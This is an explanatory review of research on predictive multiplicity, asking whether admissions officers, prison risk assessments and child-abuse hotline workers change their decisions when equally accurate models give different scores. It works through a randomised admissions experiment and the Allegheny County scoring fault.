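# Do expert decision-makers' judgements change with arbitrary differences in algorithmic scores?

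## What arbitrary variation is, and how to tell whether it reaches a decision

Universities, courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies now often give their staff a computed score for each case. The score estimates something about a person, such as the probability that a released prisoner will reoffend, and a trained professional reads it alongside the rest of the file before deciding. The algorithm is a decision aid, because the professional keeps the authority to decide. Institutions usually defend this arrangement by arguing that the professional will correct the algorithm's mistakes.

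The same person, with the same file, can receive different scores from two equally accurate models, or from one model before and after retraining. Such differences are called arbitrary variation because they come from how a model was built or run, not from any difference between the people assessed. Whether this variation matters depends on how the professional uses the score.

### One applicant, several scores

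Suppose a university trains a model on its past admissions decisions and shows its staff a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. Ana, an invented applicant, scores 7. Her score can change even if her grades, essays and school stay the same. The training program may draw random numbers to set the model's starting values or to choose which past records it uses at each step, and a number called the random seed fixes those draws. Running the same code on the same records with a different seed produces a slightly different model, which gives Ana a 6. If the university instead trains the model on records from another year, when it happened to admit more students from schools like hers, she scores 8. If it uses a simpler type of model, which adds up points for grades and activities but cannot pick up combinations of them, she scores 5.

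All four models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual applicants. Suppose each classifies 850 of 1,000 past applicants correctly, an accuracy of 85 per cent. If two of the models misclassify the same 150 people, they agree about everyone, but if they misclassify entirely different people, they disagree about 300. Their accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many people are misclassified.

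Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models of equivalent accuracy give different predictions for the same individual. They count accuracies as equivalent if they are functionally indistinguishable, even if not identical. Almost any choice made in developing a model can produce predictive multiplicity, including the input features, the training records, the type of model and the random numbers used at the start. Better techniques do not necessarily remove it. More flexible models can fit the data more closely, but they are also more sensitive to small changes in training, so a gain in accuracy may come with more disagreement between models' predictions for individuals.

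Some of these choices are more arbitrary than others. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes choices that developers make deliberately to get a known effect, choices that merely follow convention, and choices, like the random seed, whose effect nobody knows until the model is trained. Most real choices are a mixture. The seed is the clearest case of an arbitrary choice. Retraining on another year's records is less clear, because the applicants or the university's priorities may have changed, and the newer model may reflect that. For Ana, the change in her score is still arbitrary, because nothing about her explains it.

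### How often comparable models disagree

Catalan prisons have used a risk-assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built new models for the same task using data on about 17,500 prison releases. They used only simple point-scoring models in which a worse record can never lower the risk score. Starting from ten random seeds, they searched for models that performed nearly as well as the best they had found and whose error rates differed little between demographic groups. They found 78, any of which could plausibly have been put into service.

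They then compared the 78 models' predictions of whether each of 1,881 people released in 2019 would return to prison for a new crime within five years. Two randomly chosen models made the same yes-or-no prediction for a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time. For nearly 70 per cent of people, all 78 models agreed. For the rest, the models disagreed mostly when scores were close to the cut-off, the score at which the prediction changes from no to yes.

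Singh and Castillo also calculated the most that the models could have disagreed. If *r* models in a pool of *K* classify a person wrongly, each of them disagrees with each of the *K* − *r* models that are right, which makes *r*(*K* − *r*) disagreeing pairs. The total over all people is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across them. With 78 models that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time (an assumed rate, for illustration), agreement between a random pair could fall to about 57 per cent. The actual models agreed much more than the worst case for their error rates, because they tended to make mistakes about the same people, even though their weights on individual facts varied considerably.

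Earlier estimates on other data are higher. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite two for COMPAS, a much-studied dataset for predicting reoffending among defendants. Multiplicity affected 44 per cent of the people tested in an analysis with linear models and 69.4 per cent in one with decision trees. These figures should be compared with the roughly 30 per cent of people in the Catalan data on whom the pool was not unanimous, rather than with the 9 per cent disagreement between random pairs of models. The comparison is still loose. Singh and Castillo examined only the models that their search returned, and a search designed to flip each person's prediction might find more people affected. Their requirements on fairness and on the direction of effects also shrank the set of acceptable models. They studied one type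 of model for one prison system, and they counted yes-or-no predictions, which give two models much less room to differ than a ten-step score like Ana's.

The result shows that many comparable models can exist without widespread disagreement, but the remaining disagreement may still be harmful. In cases near the cut-off, the recorded evidence favours neither outcome, and a professional is likely to be unsure about many of them too. Professionals have the most reason to rely on a score when they are unsure. Singh and Castillo did not test how prison staff respond to different models' scores, and they list this as future work.

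### Why critics object

The objection is mainly about justification. Black and colleagues ask how an institution can justify an adverse result to someone whom an equally accurate model would have treated better. It cannot say that it chose the most accurate model, because the other was just as accurate. Meyer and colleagues describe a company that uses one model to pick candidates for interview and rejects a woman whom a second model, equally good at finding promising people, would have selected. If the company never considered the second model, she may feel that the procedure was unfair, even if the people it hired were good. American lenders also face a legal difficulty, because they must give applicants reasons for refusing credit.

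Creel and Hellman, however, whose argument Black and colleagues summarise, hold that arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions is wrong only when many institutions use the same algorithm and so shut the same person out everywhere. Otherwise, a candidate whom one employer rejects for an arbitrary reason can apply to another. This argument is weak for bail hearings and child-protection inquiries, where there is no second court or agency to try. Kim, another legal scholar, points out that nobody was entitled to the more favourable model. That seems right, but the institution still has no reason to offer for its decision.

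Meyer and colleagues also surveyed members of the public. Respondents thought that multiplicity threatened the fairness of a model's outcomes, but not that it made the model inappropriate to use. They most preferred to have a human expert decide the cases on which models disagree, and least preferred to choose the outcome at random, which some philosophers favour. If the expert also sees one of the disputed scores, this remedy works only to the extent that the expert's decision does not depend on which score is shown.

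### Measuring the effect on decisions

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, propose a measure of this, which they call algorithmic sensitivity. It is the average change in the rate of favourable decisions when the professional sees the more favourable of two possible scores for the same cases:

AS = E[Y(high score shown) − Y(low score shown)]

Y is 1 if the decision favours the person and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over the people concerned. "High" means more favourable to the person, so in a risk assessment the high score is the one that indicates lower risk. If decisions are favourable 40 per cent of the time when the better score is shown and 30 per cent of the time when the worse one is shown, AS is 0.10. AS can be calculated without deciding which decision is correct, so it can be used in fields such as admissions, where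 no later event proves a decision right or wrong.

Suppose that two models score 1,000 people and disagree about 400 of them, and that AS among those 400 is 0.10. If decision-makers saw the higher score instead of the lower one for all 400, the number of favourable decisions would differ by 40. The other 600 people get the same score from either model, so the choice of model makes no difference to them. The difference is therefore 10 per cent of the disputed cases and 4 per cent of all cases.

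An institution that swapped one model for the other might not notice any effect. If each model gives the more favourable score to 200 of the 400, and staff respond equally in both groups, favourable decisions rise by about 20 in one group and fall by about 20 in the other, so the overall approval rate stays the same.

AS measures a net effect because it is an average. For any one person, the difference between the two possible decisions is +1, 0 or −1. A value of −1 means that the higher score did harm, which could happen if a reader who distrusts the algorithm goes through a highly rated file with extra suspicion. Lee and colleagues allow for such responses in their definition. Suppose that the higher score wins a favourable decision for 60 of the 400 people and loses it for 20 others. AS is (60 − 20)/400, again 0.10, but 80 decisions depended on the score instead of 40. If the higher score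 helps 50 people and harms 50, AS is zero, although the choice of model determined the outcome for 100 people.

An AS of zero rules out an overall shift in one direction, but it does not prove that each decision was unaffected. Researchers cannot identify the 100 people, because a professional normally decides each case once, seeing only one score. Breaking the results down by type of case or by reviewer can reveal opposite effects, but only if those effects vary with a characteristic that was recorded.

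### Four ways to respond to a score

A value near zero also does not show what the professionals were doing. They may ignore the score. They may discount it, giving it some weight but treating a 6 and a 7 as the same. They may detect errors by checking the score against the file and setting it aside where the two conflict. Or they may follow the score, so that their decisions change when it does. Following a score despite available evidence that it is wrong is called automation bias.

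The four behaviours lead to different expectations, which the table sets out in simplified form.

| Behaviour | Two comparable models differ slightly | Two comparable models differ widely | The file shows that the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the score | No effect on the decision | No effect | No effect |
| Discounting small differences | No effect | Decision may change | Depends on the size of the error |
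| Detecting errors | Decision may change | Decision may change | Little or no effect |
| Following the score | Decision may change | Decision changes more often | Wrong score carries through |

Skill at detecting errors offers little protection against arbitrary variation. If one model gives Ana a 6 and a comparable model gives her a 7, neither score is a mistake, and nothing in her file counts against either. An admissions officer who is excellent at catching faulty scores might still judge Ana differently depending on which score they see.

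Ignoring and discounting are harder to tell apart, because both produce an AS near zero when the gaps are small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate low weight on the score from discounting. If staff decide well without the score, the institution is paying for a tool that has no effect, and a new policy that gives the score more weight may end their indifference. Staff who discount are using the tool, and a large enough gap between models could still change their judgements. The same person may do all of these things, depending on the case.

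### Which tests come closest

The best test is to choose at random between comparable models. Researchers compute both models' scores for every case in advance, and chance determines which one the professional sees (the displayed score). Everything else about the case and the procedure stays the same. Lee and colleagues did this in college admissions, in what appears to be the only experiment of its kind in live use. They explain that a more direct experiment, in which some applicants were deliberately given a less favourable score, would be unethical because it would knowingly disadvantage them. Choosing at random between two equally defensible models avoids this objection, because the institution might have used either one anyway.

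Arbitrary variation can also come from accidental errors, when a technical fault shows staff the wrong scores while they are making real decisions. Researchers can later compare each displayed score with the one that should have appeared. As with a new random seed, the difference comes from the system, not the person. But the displayed score is wrong, so an attentive professional could detect the error. Faults may also affect some kinds of case more than others, such as those with incomplete records, which would make a fair comparison harder.

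Studies of arbitrary cut-offs compare people whose scores fall just on either side of a line, such as the one between moderate and high risk. They are relevant because a new seed could move a person across that line, and most disagreement in the Catalan results occurs near it. However, these studies compare different people, even if similar ones, and they measure the effect of a label. Decision-makers may respond much more strongly to a label than to a small change in the underlying score.

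Changes in recommendations are less like arbitrary variation in scores. A recommendation explicitly states what to do, whereas a score only estimates a probability or a rank. When an agency rewrites the rule that turns scores into recommendations, similar cases can receive different advice before and after the change. Officials may follow the new advice for reasons that a change of random seed would not give them: they may take it for official policy, or they may now have to explain any override (a decision that departs from the recommendation).

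Planting wrong advice is the least direct test of whether arbitrary variation reaches a decision. Researchers deliberately give participants wrong advice, usually in practice cases, and count how many accept it. This measures automation bias well, but the planted advice contradicts the evidence, whereas two comparable models may each give a defensible answer. Decisions about practice cases also have no consequences for anyone.

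This order reflects how closely the research addresses the question, not how good it is. A carefully randomised exercise with planted errors may provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than an accidental fault, but that evidence concerns a different behaviour.

Trials that compare a score with no score are common, but they do not belong in the ranking because they measure the effect of having a score at all. Suppose that officials approve 30 per cent of cases when they see no score. When they see a score from one of two models, chosen at random, they approve 40 per cent of the cases that display the higher number and 20 per cent of those that display the lower. If there are equal numbers of each, the approval rate is 30 per cent with or without scores, so the trial finds no effect on approvals although AS is 0.20. A trial can also find an effect when AS is zero, if the mere presence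 of a score makes officials more cautious whatever the number. Looking separately at people with high and low scores does not solve the problem, because the trial still never assigns two different numbers to comparable people.

### When models agree and actions differ

Disagreement between models can also be reduced before anyone sees a score. Reconcile, a procedure devised by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, finds a group of people on whom two models differ, checks both against the recorded outcomes for that group, corrects the one that fits worse, and repeats this until little disagreement remains. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested it on five widely used datasets in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* and found that pairs of models ended up making almost identical predictions.

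Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) show in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that two models can agree approximately on almost every individual and still lead to different actions, with substantially higher losses. In their proof, a hospital treats a patient if the predicted probability of illness is above one half, and there are two equally common kinds of patient. If the gap in their formula is set to two percentage points, the first model predicts 49 per cent for one kind and 47 per cent for the other, while the second predicts 51 and 49. The models' average squared errors differ by only 0.0004, but half of the patients would be treated under the second model and not under the first.

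Reconciling the models can then lead to worse decisions. In the example, the patients with predictions of 49 and 51 per cent are actually healthy, and the others are ill. Using the first model, the hospital treats nobody, which is the right decision for half of its patients. The Reconcile procedure raises that model's predictions to match the second's. The two models now agree on every patient, but the hospital treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones. Du and colleagues propose a modified procedure that accounts for the action as well as the prediction.

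The example is deliberately extreme, since neither model can tell the ill from the healthy. The decision-maker is also a formula rather than a doctor, and it always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. A doctor who discounts small differences would regard 49 and 51 per cent as the same information and look for other evidence. If the hospital has made 50 per cent a binding rule, the doctor cannot do that, and a difference of two percentage points determines who gets treatment.

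## College admissions: one of two models' scores, chosen at random

In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, a highly selective American university randomly chose which of two models' scores its admissions officers saw for each application. No score could admit or reject anyone automatically, so the scores could affect outcomes only through the people who handled the applications. Lee and colleagues, who built the models and ran the experiment with the university's admissions leadership, estimate that showing the more favourable score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that officers' decisions were largely invariant to the choice of model. Their data support a weaker conclusion, that a large average effect is unlikely but a moderate one is not. A sign error in the published results also hides some evidence that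 officers responded when the two scores were further apart.

### What the scores were for

*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes the university's older system for sorting applications before anyone read them. The admissions office used scores from the SAT and ACT, standardised tests common in American admissions, to divide applicants into top, middle and bottom pools. Staff began with the top pool, but someone read every application. In 2019–20 the top pool held 56.6 per cent of applicants and 83.1 per cent of those eventually admitted.

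The system stopped working when the university made the tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. As a replacement, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims trained a model on 10,598 of the 13,248 applications from 2019–20 to predict which applicants the university had admitted. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used information such as school grades, intended subject, activities and demographic details, but not SAT or ACT results, transcripts, recommendation letters or the essays written for that university. The researchers tested it on the other 2,650 applications. A top pool made up of the model's highest-ranked applicants contained 91.9 per cent of those admitted, compared with 82.5 per cent for the test-based pool of the same size.

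The proposed design divided applicants into ten equal pools by their predicted probability of admission, with the highest probabilities in pool 10. Officers would see the pool but not the probability. In a pool with an admission rate of 90 per cent, nine in ten applicants may be certain to get in and the rest may have no chance, because the model lacks the information that distinguishes them. For the same reason, someone in pool 10 is not necessarily a stronger applicant than someone in pool 9. An officer who accepted this reasoning would have good reason to discount a difference of one pool.

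The rankings were also unstable. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Lee, Harvey and colleagues used four years of data from the same university to measure how much an applicant's rank depended on arbitrary modelling choices. Under any one admissions policy, at most 9 per cent of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the rankings were perfectly stable.

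### Two models and a random draw

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims had argued that only a randomised trial could show how such a model affected final decisions. For the trial, Lee and colleagues trained two models with the same input features and procedure. They trained Model 1 on one past year of admissions decisions and Model 2 on two. The models had similar overall accuracy. Model 2 did slightly better on applications kept out of training, but it used older records, which might no longer reflect how the office chose students.

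The ethical case for choosing between the models at random depended on this balance. The university's leaders also had a practical interest in how sensitive their staff were to the scores.

Each model ranked the applicants by predicted probability of admission, and the researchers converted the ranking into deciles from 1 to 10, with 10 the most favourable. Officers saw one of the two numbers beside each applicant's materials and did not know which model had produced it. The score was meant as a coarse signal that officers could use to read high-scoring applications earlier, or to look again at applicants who might otherwise receive little attention. The random draw assigned 9,765 applications to Model 1 and 9,780 to Model 2. The two groups were much alike. For example, women made up 29.8 per cent of the first and 31.0 per cent of the second.

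The models gave different deciles to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73.2 per cent. The gap was one decile for 6,375 of them, but three or more for about one applicant in five. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the range, where the scores were least decisive. Neither model scored applicants higher overall. The average score was 5.48 under both, and Model 1 gave the higher score in 50.1 per cent of the cases where they differed.

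The experiment compares models trained on different years of admissions records, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the random seed. Model 2 scored applicants from underrepresented minorities 0.48 deciles higher on average than Model 1, and first-generation applicants (those whose parents did not attend college) 0.51 deciles higher. Lee and colleagues attribute this to differences in admission patterns between the training years. Part of the disagreement between the models may therefore reflect a change in the admissions office's priorities. Lee and colleagues suggest training models on random subsets of the same records to isolate the part due to chance.

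### From disagreement to an estimate

Lee and colleagues rely on every applicant having had two scores before the draw, which lets them avoid the problems with two simpler comparisons. Comparing all the applicants shown with Model 1's score to all those shown with Model 2's would reveal little, because gains and losses would largely cancel. A comparison of applicants shown with an 8 and applicants shown with a 6 would be misleading, because their records also differ.

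They first set aside the 5,240 applicants with identical scores, for whom the draw changed nothing that an officer could see. These applicants provide a useful check, because their admission rates should not depend on the model. The rates differed by 0.34 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.79. (The standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if the experiment were repeated.)

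They then split the disputed cases by which model had given the higher score. Within each group, chance alone determined whether the officer saw the higher or the lower score, so the difference in admission rates estimates the effect of showing the higher score.

| Disputed cases | Applicants | Admitted when the higher score was shown | Admitted when the lower score was shown | Difference, in percentage points (standard error) |
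|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (0.46) |

The final step averages the two differences, weighting each by its group's share of the disputed cases:

AS = (0.501 × 0.29) + (0.499 × 0.56) ≈ 0.42 percentage points

The standard error of this average is 0.33. If the displayed score had no average effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 21 per cent of the time.

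An earlier version of the paper called this quantity "algorithmic reliance". The revised term, "algorithmic sensitivity", fits better because the experiment measured whether officers' decisions changed, not whether they trusted the score.

### Scores can predict admission without influencing it

Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in, and the pattern was almost identical for the two models. But Lee and colleagues had trained both models to predict admission, so admission rates would rise with the scores even if every officer ignored them. The pattern therefore does not establish that the scores were "consequential inputs" into the process, although Lee and colleagues said it did in the earlier version.

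When Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims tested their model on the university's past applications, its predicted admission rates for the ten pools matched the actual rates almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. The officers who made those decisions could not have used the predictions, because the model did not yet exist. The rates matched because the model had learned to recognise the kinds of applicant that officers tended to choose.

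The two-model design can separate a score's influence on decisions from its ability to predict them, because each disputed applicant also had a score that was not displayed. If officers used the displayed score, it should be more closely related to their decisions than the hidden one, and if they ignored it, the two should predict admission about equally well. An AS near zero favours the view that officers ignored the displayed score, but how strongly depends on the precision of the estimate.

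### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 per cent of disputed applicants whose lower score was shown were admitted, so an increase of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The data are also reasonably compatible with no effect, or with a small one in the opposite direction.

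The university admitted roughly 1,060 people from the whole sample. Applied to the 14,305 disputed cases, the estimate amounts to about 60 more admissions if officers saw the higher score in every case than if they saw the lower one. The interval runs from about 30 fewer admissions to 150 more.

With about 7,150 disputed applicants on each side of the comparison, the experiment had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect only if it was about 0.9 percentage points or more. To have the same chance of detecting a relative increase of one tenth, from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent, it would have needed between 38,000 and 40,000 disputed applicants on each side, which would take more than five admissions cycles at this university.

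Lee and colleagues also estimated AS separately for eight demographic groups. None of the estimates differed significantly from zero. All eight were positive, but they are not independent because the groups overlap. Men and women together are the same people as domestic and international applicants together. Some estimates are also very imprecise. For the 1,740 disputed applicants from underrepresented minorities, AS was +1.56 points with a standard error of 1.24, giving a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +4.0. Lee and colleagues write that randomisation did not produce differential harm across the groups. The estimates are consistent with that, but they do not rule out a substantial effect for applicants from underrepresented minorities.

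### The distance between the scores

If officers follow the score, a gap between 3 and 8 should affect them more than a gap between 5 and 6. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each gap size. They report that the effects changed sign from one size to the next without a consistent pattern, and they think the few significant results are unlikely to reflect a real response.

However, Lee and colleagues' table has the wrong sign for every effect in the half where Model 1 gave the higher score. The clearest case is when Model 1's score was three deciles higher. The university admitted 5.3 per cent of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.6 per cent when they saw the lower one. The effect is therefore +3.7 points, but the table gives −3.7, and Lee and colleagues discuss it as a significant negative result. The overall result for that half is correct. With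 the signs corrected, the effects for each size of score gap average about +0.4 points, in line with the published overall estimate, whereas the printed figures average less than half of that.

The next table gives the corrected effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means that showing the higher score increased admissions. The last column combines the two directions in proportion to their size, a calculation Lee and colleagues did not make. The table leaves out 55 applicants with gaps of more than six deciles, for whom they give no separate results.

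| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Model 1 gave the higher score | Model 2 gave the higher score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 (0.8) | −0.3 (0.8) | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 (1.0) | +1.4 (0.9) | +1.3 (0.7) |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 (1.1) | +1.0 (0.9) | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 (1.4) | +3.7 (1.6) | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 (2.3) | −4.7 (1.9) | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 (2.4) | 0.0 (3.5) | +1.2 (2.1) |

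The corrected results are less erratic than the printed ones. At gaps of one, two and three deciles, which cover 87 per cent of the disputed applicants, the effects in the two directions have the same sign, and the combined effect rises with the gap. A one-decile difference had no detectable effect, while a three-decile difference raised the admission rate by 2.4 percentage points. This is roughly what one would expect if officers discount small differences but respond to larger ones.

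The larger gaps do not fit this account. When the scores differ by four deciles, the results for the two directions conflict, and at five the higher score appears to have harmed applicants in both. The published rates imply that, at five deciles, the university admitted one of 230 applicants whose higher score was shown and 11 of 232 whose lower score was shown. Standard errors are unreliable with so few admissions, although the difference is large enough that chance is not an entirely convincing explanation.

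Three of the 12 effects are significant at the 5 per cent level. If the displayed score never mattered, three or more would be significant by chance in about one experiment in fifty. The strongest effect, at a gap of three deciles, has a published p-value of 0.001. Multiplying this by 12, a standard and rather strict correction for the number of tests, gives 0.012, still below 0.05.

Whether there appears to be an effect depends on the smallest gap included. Combining gaps of four to six deciles gives an effect of about −0.7 points (standard error 0.8), which suggests no response. Combining three to six gives +1.0 (0.5), and combining two to six gives +1.1 (0.4), which would count as significant if the test had been planned in advance. But all these calculations were made after seeing the results. They justify a new experiment with the grouping fixed in advance, but they do not show that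 officers followed the larger differences.

The same error affects an analysis of high-scoring applicants. Lee and colleagues thought the overall estimate might be small only because many disputed applicants had almost no chance of admission, whatever score was shown, so they looked at the 3,561 to whom at least one model had given a 9 or a 10. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points and two significant results in opposite directions. With the signs corrected, the average is about +0.5 (standard error 1.0), and both significant results are positive. About 9 per cent of this group were admitted when the lower score was shown, so an increase of a quarter in that rate is again within the confidence interval. The analysis makes it less likely that applicants with almost no chance concealed a very large effect, but it gives no stronger evidence of insensitivity than the full sample.

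### When one applicant's place depends on another's

Lee and colleagues define an applicant's possible outcomes by the score shown for that applicant alone. But a university with limited places cannot decide each case in isolation, because if a higher score gets Ana admitted, another applicant loses a place.

Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, study this dependence mathematically. They call a selection rule unstable to the extent that adding one new applicant can change the decisions on existing ones. When places are limited, every rule is somewhat unstable. A school that ranks everyone and admits from the top will displace one person for each stronger newcomer, but a school that wants a balanced class may have to change several decisions. In one of their examples, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists.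 Too few cellists apply, so it turns down some violinists and gives the spare places to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits the cellist, and three existing decisions change because it also admits a violinist it would otherwise have rejected and turns down two bassists it would have admitted.

Changing one applicant's score can affect other applicants' chances, much as adding an applicant can. These effects probably do not distort the experiment's main comparison very much, because the draw was random and a person displaced by someone else's higher score was about as likely to be in one group as in the other. They matter more for predicting what would happen if the university changed models. In a class of fixed size, showing everyone's higher score would change who was admitted rather than create the estimated 60 extra places. This could affect even applicants who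 received the same score from both models.

A score can also affect admissions without changing anyone's opinion of an applicant. Lee, Harvey and colleagues report, from conversations with the admissions team, that officers add good applicants to the class as they read. Good applicants far outnumber the places, so the class may be full before officers reach someone equally strong. If a higher score leads an officer to open Ana's file earlier, it may help her even though the officer would have judged the file the same way a month later. AS includes both this route and any direct influence on judgement, because Lee and colleagues measured only the final decision. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether a score changed a reader's first impression but later review removed the effect.

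### Ignoring or discounting

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the small average effect. Officers may have largely ignored the scores and relied on their own reading of the essays, letters and school background. Or they may have used the scores as a rough guide but discounted differences that seemed too small to be informative. The university had presented the scores as coarse signals, which would have encouraged either response.

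The experiment cannot separate officers who discount the scores from those who ignore them, partly because it randomised what officers could see, not what they looked at. Some may never have looked at the score. The analysis by gap could in principle help, since large differences should affect officers who discount the scores but not those who ignore them. The corrected effects at two and three deciles point towards discounting, but the results at four and five are too inconsistent to be conclusive. A future experiment could also leave the score off some applications at random. Any resulting change in admissions would show that at least some officers had been using it.

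The result may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one university in one admissions cycle, with experienced staff who had detailed files and wide discretion. Lee and colleagues warn that arbitrary differences may matter more where decision-makers have less expertise or where the score affects the outcome more directly. They also stress that a null result would not make the models fair or justify using them in admissions.

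The models have probably changed since the experiment. In June 2023, the United States Supreme Court effectively banned the use of race in college admissions. When Lee, Harvey and colleagues removed race data from the university's ranking model, the results became more arbitrary for most applicants. Officers who now use a model without race data may see scores that depend more on which model was chosen, the kind of arbitrary difference that the experiment tested.

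Other universities have given scores more control over how closely applications are read. The University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE for graduate admissions until 2020. Reviewers were asked only to validate applicants with very high or very low scores, and to spend most of their time on those for whom the system's prediction was uncertain. Under such a rule, switching to an equally accurate model could move an applicant from a full reading to a brief check, giving the reviewer less chance to notice that the score was a poor guide.

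## Child-abuse hotline screening: scores that were wrong by accident

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child-abuse hotline staff a computed risk score. A technical fault that lasted until February 2019 made many of those scores wrong. Unlike the scores in the admissions experiment, the errors were not random, but researchers could later compare the score a worker saw with the one the tool should have shown for the same family. Workers often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, which they could do because the information missing from the score was still in the file. That safeguard does not help when the choice is between two sound models.

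### From a phone call to an investigation

Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which opens an investigation, or screen it out. They have no discretion over some reports, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse, which must be investigated. Workers have the caller's account and can look up the family in the county's records, which hold hundreds of items on earlier welfare contacts, criminal history and behavioural health. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20.

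*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool produces the score. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. Each model scores every child in the report by placing the predicted probability in one of 20 ranked bands. The worker sees only the highest of all these scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the label's name, workers in the period studied could still screen out a labelled report with a supervisor's approval.

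Suppose a report concerns two children. The first has a removal score of 12 and a re-report score of 15, and the second has a removal score of 17 and a re-report score of 14. The worker sees a 17 and no label. If the county retrains the removal model and the second child's removal score rises to 18, the worker sees an 18 with a label and needs permission to screen the report out. If the 18 had come from the re-report model instead, the worker would see it without a label.

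### How the scores went wrong

Some of the tool's database queries returned zero even though the county's records contained relevant history, so the tool scored the affected families as if that history did not exist. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that call workers did not know about the fault but could still open the databases that held the correct information. Researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data.

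Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, who reworked their analysis in 2022 under the same main title, give counts for 10,946 reports received between August 2016 and December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53 per cent of them, too high in 24 per cent and correct in only 22 per cent, although most errors were small. The fault also removed most of the labels that workers should have seen:

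| | Label displayed | No label displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score required a label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score required no label | 41 | 8,056 |

Families with long records were more exposed to these errors, because a false zero changes nothing for a family with no history. The errors were therefore not a random sample, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case.

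The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because some information changed after the original decision, such as which adult was recorded as the perpetrator. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated score, workers would appear to have spotted a risk that only the investigation revealed. According to both papers, these later changes probably had little effect on the scores, but neither measures how much of the apparent correction came from them.

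### What workers did with wrong scores

Workers took the tool into account after it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 per cent, probably because the agency investigated as many reports as its resources allowed, but the rate for reports whose recalculated score required a label rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Workers did not always follow the label. They screened in 66 per cent of the reports that displayed one, and 57 per cent of those that displayed one by mistake.

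Reports with similar displayed scores provide clearer evidence that workers used other information. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in nearly 60 per cent of those whose scores were too low, but only around 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified, because the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in the same range. For reports that should have carried a label, the screen-in rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

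Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest band, they screened in reports with inflated scores at about the same rate as reports for which the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about avoiding a missed case of harm than about avoiding an unnecessary investigation.

None of this proves that workers noticed an error and disregarded the score. The recalculated score summarises records that workers could read for themselves, so their decisions would match it better than the displayed score even if they had never seen a score. The change in decisions when the tool was introduced is better evidence that the scores had some influence.

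### What the 2022 analysis changed

The first paper mainly compared screen-in rates. Fogliato and colleagues ran regressions on 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, controlling for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Screen-in rates were higher in their sample than in the first paper's, but the shift was similar. The rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent for reports whose recalculated score required a label, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent for the others. They found no comparable shift between 2015 and the first part of 2016, before the tool was in use, so a longer-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

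The label cannot explain most of the rise. More than two-thirds of the reports that should have carried a label did not display one, yet workers screened them in about as often as those that did. Most of the unlabelled reports still showed fairly high scores, which may have been enough to attract attention. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that introducing the tool made workers look harder at a family's history in general. In that case, the tool would have changed decisions even where the displayed score had no effect.

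The regressions also show that the effect of the displayed score is hard to isolate. Among reports with the same recalculated score, those shown with too low a score had about 70 per cent higher odds of being investigated than those shown with the correct one. The lower score is unlikely to have caused this. These families were probably at greater risk in ways that the recalculated score missed, since investigations of them also led to services more often. If low displayed scores did discourage some investigations, this extra risk could have hidden the effect.

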